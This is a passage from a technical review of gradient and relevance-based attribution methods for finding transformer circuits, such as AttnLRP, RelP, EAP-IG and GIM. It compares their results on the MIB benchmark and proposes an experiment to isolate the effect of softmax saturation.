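Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, criticised earlier rules that simply stopped relevance at the softmax. They approximate each nonlinear operation with a first-order Taylor expansion and treat whatever the expansion leaves over as a constant term, which absorbs some of the relevance. For products, they give half of the relevance to each factor, and this is where GIM's halving comes from. Their softmax rule, in this notation, is

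$$R_{s_j} = s_j\Big(R_{A_j} - A_j \sum_k R_{A_k}\Big).$$

This looks like a new way through the softmax, but it brings back the ordinary gradient. If we write the relevance of each weight as $R_{A_k} = A_k c_k$, the rule becomes

$$R_{s_j} = s_j A_j\Big(c_j - \sum_k A_k c_k\Big),$$

which is the score times the familiar softmax gradient, with $c$ in place of $g$. Saturation and self-repair therefore make it vanish in the same way. In the two-position head, less than 0.3% of the relevance that reaches the attention weights goes on to the scores, and the constant term absorbs the rest.

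Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP gives more faithful attributions than competing methods, including integrated gradients, on Llama 2, Mixtral and several other transformers. It also did well in GIM's token experiments. A method could achieve both results with a poor estimate for queries and keys, as long as it follows the values, MLPs and normalisation steps well.

Relevance scores also depend on details that don't affect the model's output. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) illustrates this with the product $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$. If the network multiplies 2 and 3 first, the halving rule gives the three factors relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 and 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. The gradients are the same in both cases, and removing any one factor lowers the output by 24. The halving in GIM has the same weakness. *Revisiting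 LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman et al., 2025) adds that existing rules for transformers overlook positional encoding, so the relevances don't sum as they should.

### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, brought these rules into circuit research. Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the form of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a *propagation coefficient* $\rho$, which is what remains of a component's relevance after dividing out its activation:

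$$(z' - z)^\top \rho .$$

Like attribution patching, RelP needs two forward passes and one backward pass. For GPT-2 and Pythia, it changes the ordinary backward pass with only two rules. It holds the scale in layer normalisation fixed, and it replaces the slope of an activation function with the neuron's output divided by its input. For GELU, $x\,\Phi(x)$, this ratio is $\Phi(x)$. In the gated MLPs of Qwen2 and Gemma 2, RelP also halves the products.

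The GELU rule is exact if the neuron's corrupted input is zero, because the ratio is the slope of the line from the origin to the neuron's current state. At an input of −0.75, GELU is almost flat, but moving the input to 0 changes the output by 0.17. The ratio predicts this change correctly, while the ordinary gradient predicts almost no change. The rule doesn't help with a neuron that is fully off. If the input goes from −3 to +3, the output rises by 3, but the rule predicts only 0.008.

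Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP with 100 prompt pairs from the indirect object task in eight models. They patched the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs, and computed the Pearson correlation between the true effects and the estimates. The table shows the correlation for attribution patching and then for RelP in five of the models:

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
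|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP was better than attribution patching in 23 of 24 comparisons across the eight models. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 small, where attribution patching was already very accurate. The jump from 0.20 to 0.99 may come largely from the first MLP in GPT-2 small, where attribution patching is known to fail.

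These gains can't come from a better treatment of the softmax. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues describe a rule that holds attention weights fixed, but they used no special rule for attention, so every softmax kept its ordinary gradient. They also didn't score queries and keys separately. Fixing the normalisation scale is a likely cause, since the largest gains were for whole MLP outputs and residual streams, and Kramár and colleagues had predicted that fixing the scale would help with residual streams. Testing the two rules separately would show whether it is the cause.

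Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also compared RelP with integrated gradients on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. They built circuits from neurons and from sparse features, which are directions in activation space that are easier to interpret than neurons. Using one backward pass, RelP produced circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, and somewhat more faithful for neurons. Attribution patching had underestimated early components on this task. RelP does as well as integrated gradients without changing the softmax, so at least some of the error that integrated gradients corrects here probably doesn't come from softmax saturation.

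### Holding attention fixed

The simplest way to avoid a bad softmax gradient is to treat the attention weights as constants. CP-LRP, the older rule that AttnLRP was meant to improve on, does this, so all relevance goes to the values and none to the queries and keys.

This works surprisingly well for input tokens. You et al. removed one token at a time from texts given to BERT and compared the changes in output with each method's scores. On short movie-review sentences, the average correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews, the two were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Applying the fixed-attention rule to one layer at a time produced the largest gains in middle and late layers. They conclude that passing relevance through the softmax is a major source of error.

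However, their test may favour fixed attention. They removed a token by masking it so that no other token could attend to it. This removes its values from every head, and CP-LRP follows only the path through the values. The test also removes tokens one at a time, so it measures little effect from information that appears twice.

The loss from holding attention fixed is much greater in a circuit. Edges into queries and keys make up 20,880 of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small (64%), and all of them would score zero. On the indirect object task, the S-inhibition heads would lose most of their attribution, since they act mainly through the queries of the name mover heads. In a faithfulness test, a circuit without edges into queries would run on corrupted queries, however well the method had ranked the edges into values.

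### Patching effects and hidden contributions

The methods give very different answers for the two example heads. The first row is the decisive head whose query changes, and the other rows are the head with two redundant positions. The GIM column includes only its change to the softmax:

| Patched input | Activation patching | Attribution patching | AtP* correction | GIM softmax | Fixed attention |
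|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query of the decisive head | 0.999 | 0.005 | 0.999 | 0.28 | 0 |
| One redundant key | 0.0002 | 0.0013 | 0.0002 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Query that lowers both redundant scores | 0.999 | 0.003 | 0.999 | 0.14 | 0 |

AtP* is meant to estimate the first column. It is the natural choice for a shortlist to check with activation patching, where GIM's 0.07 for the redundant key would be a false positive that takes a forward pass to check. GIM is meant to estimate what the key contributes when the other key can't replace it. If we want a faithful circuit, a score of 0.0002 for both keys is the greater danger, because we would leave out both.

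The RelP paper evaluates its method by agreement with activation patching, so RelP shares AtP*'s aim, although it changes different parts of the backward pass. AttnLRP's scores are shares of the output, so they needn't match the effect of any single patch. A high correlation with activation patching is therefore good evidence for AtP* or RelP, but it is a poor test of GIM, which deliberately departs from activation patching.

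We could combine the methods by using RelP's rules for MLPs and normalisation to get the gradient on the attention weights, and AtP*'s formula to get the exact change in those weights. Redundant keys would still get no credit when we patch them one at a time. To measure the joint effect, we could put the corrupted query and all the corrupted keys into the softmax together, which gives the head's full change in attention. But this yields one number for the whole head, and we would still need a rule, such as integrated gradients, to divide it among the edges that caused it.

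## Checking the estimates and comparing the methods

An edge can get a low score because it doesn't matter or because its gradient vanished. To tell which, researchers can plot the gradient along the path, actually patch components, and patch random groups of components to bound the effects they missed. On common benchmarks, averaging gradients along a path often produces better circuits than using a single gradient. But benchmark scores also change a lot with how researchers select edges and which kind of ablation they use for scoring, so a better score doesn't prove that saturation was the problem.

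### Plotting the gradient of one edge

For one edge and one prompt pair, we can plot

$$g(\alpha) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v L\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)$$

against $\alpha$. The value at $\alpha = 1$ is the edge's EAP score, and the average over the path is the score that EAP-IG approaches with many steps. Each point takes one forward and one backward pass, which give the value for every edge at once. Twenty points are enough even for a head whose gap runs from −16 to +16, since four or five of them fall in its steep part. Each prompt pair needs its own curve, because averaging over prompts with steep parts in different places produces one low, wide hump.

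If the curve is near zero at $\alpha = 1$ but large elsewhere, the gradient vanishes on the clean prompt. If the curve is near zero everywhere, more steps won't help. Either the edge doesn't matter, or another component limits the output all along the path, as $x_1$ does in $\min(x_1, x_2)$ when $x_1$ is always smaller.

A hump in $g(\alpha)$ can appear even when EAP hasn't underestimated the effect of patching the edge, because the rest of the model also changes along this path. To check EAP's estimate, we can stay on the clean prompt and change only this edge, replacing $z_u$ with $z_u + \beta(z'_u - z_u)$ where it enters $v$. Syed and colleagues plotted the loss against $\beta$ in this way for their worst outliers. The loss at $\beta = 1$ minus the loss at $\beta = 0$ is the true patching effect, and the slope at $\beta = 0$ is EAP's estimate of it. For the query of a decisive head, the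 loss stays flat at first and then rises steeply. For one of two redundant keys, $g(\alpha)$ has a hump but the loss stays flat for every $\beta$. In that case, EAP's estimate for the single patch was correct, and EAP-IG's score for the key was a share of the two keys' joint effect.

### Checking the sum and the number of steps

Completeness holds for the edges that leave the embeddings, so with enough steps their EAP-IG scores should add up to the change in the metric. Checking each prompt pair separately is best, because a sum that is too high for one pair can cancel a sum that is too low for another. Comparing the sum of plain EAP scores over the same edges with the change in the metric shows how far the model is from linear between the two prompts.

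The other edges can have wrong scores even when this sum is correct. To check them, we can compute conductance from the same passes and compare it with the EAP-IG score. A large difference means that the edge's activation changes unevenly along the path.

When the number of steps doubles, half of the new points are the old ones, so going from five steps to ten takes only five more forward and backward passes. The new score is the mean of the old score and the score from the added points. In the earlier examples, five steps were nearly enough for the head with a gap of ±8 but recovered only half of the effect of the head with a gap of ±16. A circuit with a tight size limit might therefore include only one of the two heads at five steps.

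Doubling the steps will always change the ranking a little. Resampling the prompts and scoring again shows how much the top of the ranking changes by chance. If doubling the steps changes it more than that, five steps were too few. A stable ranking can still be wrong. When one decisive head fed another, EAP-IG's score converged to 0.27 for an edge with a true effect of 0.999. The test also doesn't work for EAP-GP, where more steps make the path longer.

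### Bounding the effects that were missed

Actually patching the top-ranked components removes the false positives, but false negatives are much harder to find. Suppose the method selects 1,000 edges for a circuit and misses one important edge among the other 31,491. Patching 300 of those at random would have about a 1% chance of finding it.

Kramár and colleagues developed a test that patches many components at once. Each run patches each component with a small probability $p$, such as 0.03, and records the change in the metric. For a component $n$, let $\bar i_+$ be the average change in the runs that patched it and $\bar i_-$ the average in the runs that didn't. Every run counts toward one of these averages, so it provides some information about every component. If effects add up, $\bar i_+ - \bar i_-$ is an unbiased estimate of the effect of patching $n$ alone.

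The test then looks for the smallest threshold $\theta$ such that the data rule out an effect of $\theta$ or more. It uses Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances:

$$t = \frac{\theta - |\bar i_+ - \bar i_-|}{\sqrt{s_+^2/c_+ + s_-^2/c_-}} ,$$

where $s_\pm$ are the standard deviations of the two groups of runs and $c_\pm$ are their sizes. The bound for the whole model comes from the component with the largest p-value. No correction for multiple tests is necessary, because the test must rule out a large effect for every component.

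As an example with invented numbers, suppose we do 10,000 runs with $p = 0.03$ on a 15-token prompt, for which GPT-2 small has 552,960 neuron activations. About 300 runs patch any given neuron and 9,700 don't. If the standard deviation is 0.2 in both groups, the denominator is 0.0117. If the largest difference among the neurons outside our list is 0.06, the bound at 99% confidence is $0.06 + 2.34 \times 0.0117$, or 0.087. We could then say that no neuron outside the list changes the metric by more than 0.087 when patched alone. This takes fewer than 2% of the runs needed to patch every neuron one at a time.

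Among half a million neurons, chance would produce a difference of about 0.06 somewhere. With four times as many runs, chance differences and the margin would both halve, and the bound would fall to 0.044. If one neuron really had an effect of 0.06, the bound would instead settle near 0.06. Kramár and colleagues observed both patterns when they bounded the effects of nodes outside the top 1,024. On a single prompt pair where a node with a large effect had been missed, the bound reached the size of that effect fairly early, but on a distribution of prompts with no such node, it kept falling.

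The bound relies on the assumption that effects add up. If components interact in pairs, the estimate for each one is off by $p$ times the sum of its interactions with the others, which can hide a real effect. Suppose a behaviour needs 21 components and fails completely if any one of them is corrupted. A random patch with $p = 0.03$ leaves the other 20 intact only 54% of the time, so the test would measure an effect of 0.54 instead of 1. Leaving the known important components out of the random patches reduces this error, as does a smaller $p$.

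The t-test also assumes that the changes are roughly normal and not skewed. Kramár and colleagues found that this tended to hold, but suggested that a bootstrap test may be more reliable. Even a valid bound covers only single patches, so two redundant keys could both be missing from the list. The test can show that a component was missed, but not why. If recomputing the attention weights exactly restores the component's score, the softmax caused the error. If blocking the gradient through one layer restores it, the cause was cancellation.

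### Two scores on a common benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), by Mueller and colleagues, compares methods on the same models and tasks. The tasks are indirect object identification (IOI), two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt (MCQA), and grade-school science questions (ARC, with an easy and a challenge set). The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and the benchmark includes only model-task pairs where the model is at least 75% accurate.

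Write $f(k)$ for the faithfulness of a circuit that keeps a proportion $k$ of the edges. MIB's two scores are

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk ,$$

which it approximates from nine circuits containing between 0.1% and 50% of the edges. Higher CPR and lower CMD are better. CPR can exceed 1, as faithfulness can, and random scores get a CMD of about 0.7.

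These are the results that *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* gives for the main gradient methods and for activation patching, which takes too much compute for most of the combinations. "Inputs" and "activations" are the versions of EAP-IG that interpolate embeddings and activations:

| Task and model | CPR: EAP | CPR: inputs | CPR: activations | CPR: activation patching | CMD: EAP | CMD: inputs | CMD: activations |
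|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 1.20 | 1.85 | 1.82 | 2.30 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.26 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.21 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 2B | 1.29 | 3.20 | 2.07 | – | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.85 | 2.08 | 1.60 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.98 | – | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
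| MCQA, Gemma-2 | 1.49 | 1.64 | 1.57 | – | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| MCQA, Llama-3.1 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.79 | – | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| ARC easy, Gemma-2 | 1.08 | 1.53 | 1.70 | – | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| ARC easy, Llama-3.1 | 0.80 | 1.04 | 0.71 | – | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| ARC challenge, Llama-3.1 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.63 | – | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

On CPR, the inputs version of EAP-IG beats EAP in all 11 combinations, with an average of 1.56 against 0.93. On CMD, it does better in four, worse in three and the same in four. Its average CMD is slightly lower (0.068 against 0.075), but only because of the indirect object task in Qwen-2.5. Averaging gradients therefore helps a lot in finding components that promote the right answer, but hardly at all in matching the full model's behaviour, as measured by CMD.

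CMD may be too insensitive to show the difference. Both scores integrate over the proportion of edges, so small circuits cover little of the range. EAP's worst failure in Hanna and colleagues' experiments, on subject-verb agreement, affected circuits of fewer than 1,000 edges, or 3% of GPT-2 small. A complete failure at those sizes would add only about 0.03 to CMD. Small differences on MCQA also mean little, because its test sets have only 50 questions each.

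Activation patching has no gradient error, but the inputs version of EAP-IG has a higher CPR in two of the three combinations of model and task where both have results. That advantage can't come from estimating single patches more accurately. It may come from how integrated gradients credits redundant components, or from how its scores interact with edge selection. In Qwen-2.5 on the indirect object task, however, EAP has a CPR of only 0.26, compared with 1.21 for activation patching, so gradient error clearly matters there. The error could come from saturation, but also from cancellation or layer normalisation.

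### GIM and the leaderboard

Corti, the healthcare AI company that developed GIM, announced that the method had reached the top of MIB's public leaderboard. Wizwand's *Circuit Localization on General*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists an average CPR of 2.13 for GIM and 1.56 for the inputs version of EAP-IG. The page's averages for EAP and both versions of EAP-IG match the table above. The leaderboard still accepts new entries, so the ranking may change.

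For their entry in the shared task, Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores of EAP and both versions of EAP-IG with those of edge pruning, which uses optimisation to learn which edges to keep. This ensemble reached a CPR of 2.43 for GPT-2 small and 1.88 for Qwen-2.5 on the indirect object task, and 1.19 for Qwen-2.5 on MCQA. It beat activation patching in all three cases. We can't rank it against GIM from these figures, because GIM's average covers more models and tasks.

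GIM's result is the best benchmark evidence for modifying the backward pass, but it doesn't show that the softmax modification is responsible. Edin and colleagues score edges with all three modifications applied together. One of the modifications, halving gradients at products, lowers the scores of edges into queries and keys more than those of edges into values. This changes the ranking even in a model with no saturation, and it further lowers scores that saturation already makes too small.

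### Gradients without a corrupted prompt

*Beyond Patching* proposes Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA), which ranks components without comparing two prompts. It uses 100 examples of a task, with five paraphrases of each, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights. It averages the gradients over the paraphrases, which should remove the effects of wording. A singular value decomposition then finds the main directions that the 100 gradients share for each layer's attention or MLP weights. A head scores highly if it contributes a lot to these directions and its layer's gradients point in similar directions across examples.

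The researchers tested the rankings on 12 tasks by patching the top-ranked heads in GPT-2 small and measuring how quickly the metric moved between its clean and corrupted values. On the six tasks in the main comparison, SCA did about as well as EAP and EAP-IG or better. On four of them, including gender bias and naming a country's capital, it beat both within the top ten heads. On indirect object identification, the top ten heads from both SCA and EAP-IG all belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand.

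SCA uses gradients only at real prompts, not at points between them, so flat regions should affect it much as they affect EAP. Its results therefore suggest that saturation isn't the main obstacle to ranking whole heads in GPT-2 small. They don't show that saturation is harmless for edges, because SCA scores a head by its value and output weights, which don't depend on that head's own softmax gradient, and doesn't score queries and keys separately. The SCA paper is also inconsistent about the direction of patching. Its formula restores clean activations in the corrupted run, but the caption to its results describes inserting corrupted activations, and the two directions can identify different components.

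### Consistent circuits that are not specific

Li and Subramani tested properties that faithfulness doesn't measure. They used EAP-IG and RelP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples, on six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Each example's circuit contained the top 10% of components (heads and MLPs) or of individual MLP neurons. A task's circuit contained the components or neurons that appeared in at least half of its examples' circuits.

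The component-level circuits were consistent. The task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of an example's circuit with EAP-IG and 78.4% with RelP. But the circuits weren't specific to their tasks. Setting a task's own EAP-IG circuit to zero reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than setting another task's circuit to zero, and the difference for RelP was 5.4 points. Neuron-level circuits were much more specific but less consistent, with the task circuit covering only about 4% of an example's circuit.

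The two methods also disagreed strongly, with an average rank correlation of 0.36 between their component scores on the same example. Changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a node overlap of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

Saturation could explain part of the disagreement between EAP-IG and RelP, because EAP-IG samples gradients away from the clean prompt while RelP keeps the ordinary softmax gradient at the clean prompt. But RelP also changes how gradients pass through normalisation and MLPs, which could contribute too. Activation patching on the same examples would show which method was closer to the true effects.

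The circuits' lack of specificity is probably a separate problem from gradient error. The circuits share many MLPs, which may matter for almost any task, and even a perfectly accurate score would rank such components highly. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLPs are about 4% of the components but up to 41% of a circuit. A circuit can therefore be faithful and free of gradient errors yet reveal little about how the model does a specific task.

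### Faithfulness changes for other reasons

The MIB results show how much edge selection matters. For Gemma-2 on the indirect object task, the inputs version of EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. These scores must come from different circuits, because a CPR of 3.20 means that faithfulness averages 3.20, while a CMD of 0.04 means that its average distance from 1 is only 0.04. The edges were most likely selected by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. If so, the same gradients produced circuits with an average faithfulness near 1 or above 3, depending only on the selection rule.

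Nikankin and colleagues' entry in the shared task deliberately changed how edges are selected. They resampled the data and removed edges whose EAP-IG scores kept changing sign, then reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges with positive scores. They also replaced the greedy search with integer programming, which optimises the whole selection at once. None of these changes affects a flat gradient, but CPR was higher than with the inputs version of EAP-IG in seven of nine combinations of model and task. CMD was mostly similar but rose from 0.14 to 0.45 for Llama-3.1 on MCQA.

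Averaging across prompts can also hide an edge that has no saturation. If an edge raises the metric by 0.5 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 0.5 on the other half, its average score is zero. Kramár and colleagues take absolute values before averaging so that such components keep their high scores, which is nearly the opposite of what Nikankin and colleagues do. Taking absolute values first suits a search for every component that matters, while Nikankin and colleagues' approach suits a search for a circuit that should consistently promote the right answer.

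The kind of ablation also has a large effect. MIB includes a version of EAP that computes activation differences from a component's average activation instead of its activation on the corrupted prompt. Both versions use the same gradients on the clean prompt, so saturation affects the gradients equally in both. Yet on the indirect object task, using the average raised CPR from 0.26 to 0.71 in Qwen-2.5 and lowered it from 1.20 to 0.29 in GPT-2 small.

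Pruning and the choice of metric can make saturation look worse than it is. Pruning can turn one missing edge into an empty circuit, as probably happened to EAP on subject-verb agreement. A flat probability metric can shrink gradients throughout the model even if no attention head is saturated. In both cases, EAP-IG might find a better circuit without correcting for saturation in any attention head.

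### An experiment to isolate saturation

To find out how much saturation matters, we need to correct the estimates for only the edges it affects and keep everything else the same. GPT-2 small is small enough that we can measure the true effect of every edge with activation patching. Patching all 32,491 edges on 100 prompt pairs takes about 3.2 million forward passes.

We would first collect the edges with a large true effect and a low EAP score, and find the cause for each. The plot of the loss against $\beta$ shows whether the edge is flat at the clean end and steep further along. To locate the flat part, we would recompute the edge's score, replacing the linear approximation with the exact change for one nonlinearity at a time (the softmax, the MLP activation function, layer normalisation or the metric). If only the exact softmax restores the score, we would classify the edge as hidden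 by attention saturation. Some edges may need several replacements, because flatness can build up over many layers.

The next step is to build circuits from EAP's scores after replacing the scores of one group of edges with their true effects. The first group would be the edges that EAP misses because of attention saturation, the second would be the other edges it misses, and the third would be an equal number of edges chosen at random. The selection rule, pruning, circuit sizes, metric and ablation would stay the same throughout. If EAP-IG helps because it corrects for attention saturation, correcting the first group should close most of the gap between EAP and EAP-IG. If correcting the second group closes it instead, the benefit comes from something else.

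*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces the gradients in both EAP and EAP-IG with RelP's coefficients on MIB. The comparison keeps the tasks and evaluation fixed, but it can't isolate the saturated edges because RelP changes all the scores at once.

Measuring the true effect of patching one edge at a time would still give redundant edges almost no credit. We should therefore build one more circuit, using the joint effect of patching both edges to score each redundant pair. If EAP-IG's advantage remained after we corrected the saturated edges' scores but disappeared after we added the joint effects, its benefit would come from sharing credit among redundant edges.

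We could also test whether EAP-IG's lead over EAP grows with saturation, without changing any scores. Within one task, we would sort the prompt pairs by how close the attention weights of the important heads are to 0 or 1 on the clean prompt, then build separate circuits from the most and least saturated pairs. If EAP-IG finds better circuits because of saturation, its lead should be largest on the most saturated pairs and nearly vanish on the least saturated ones.
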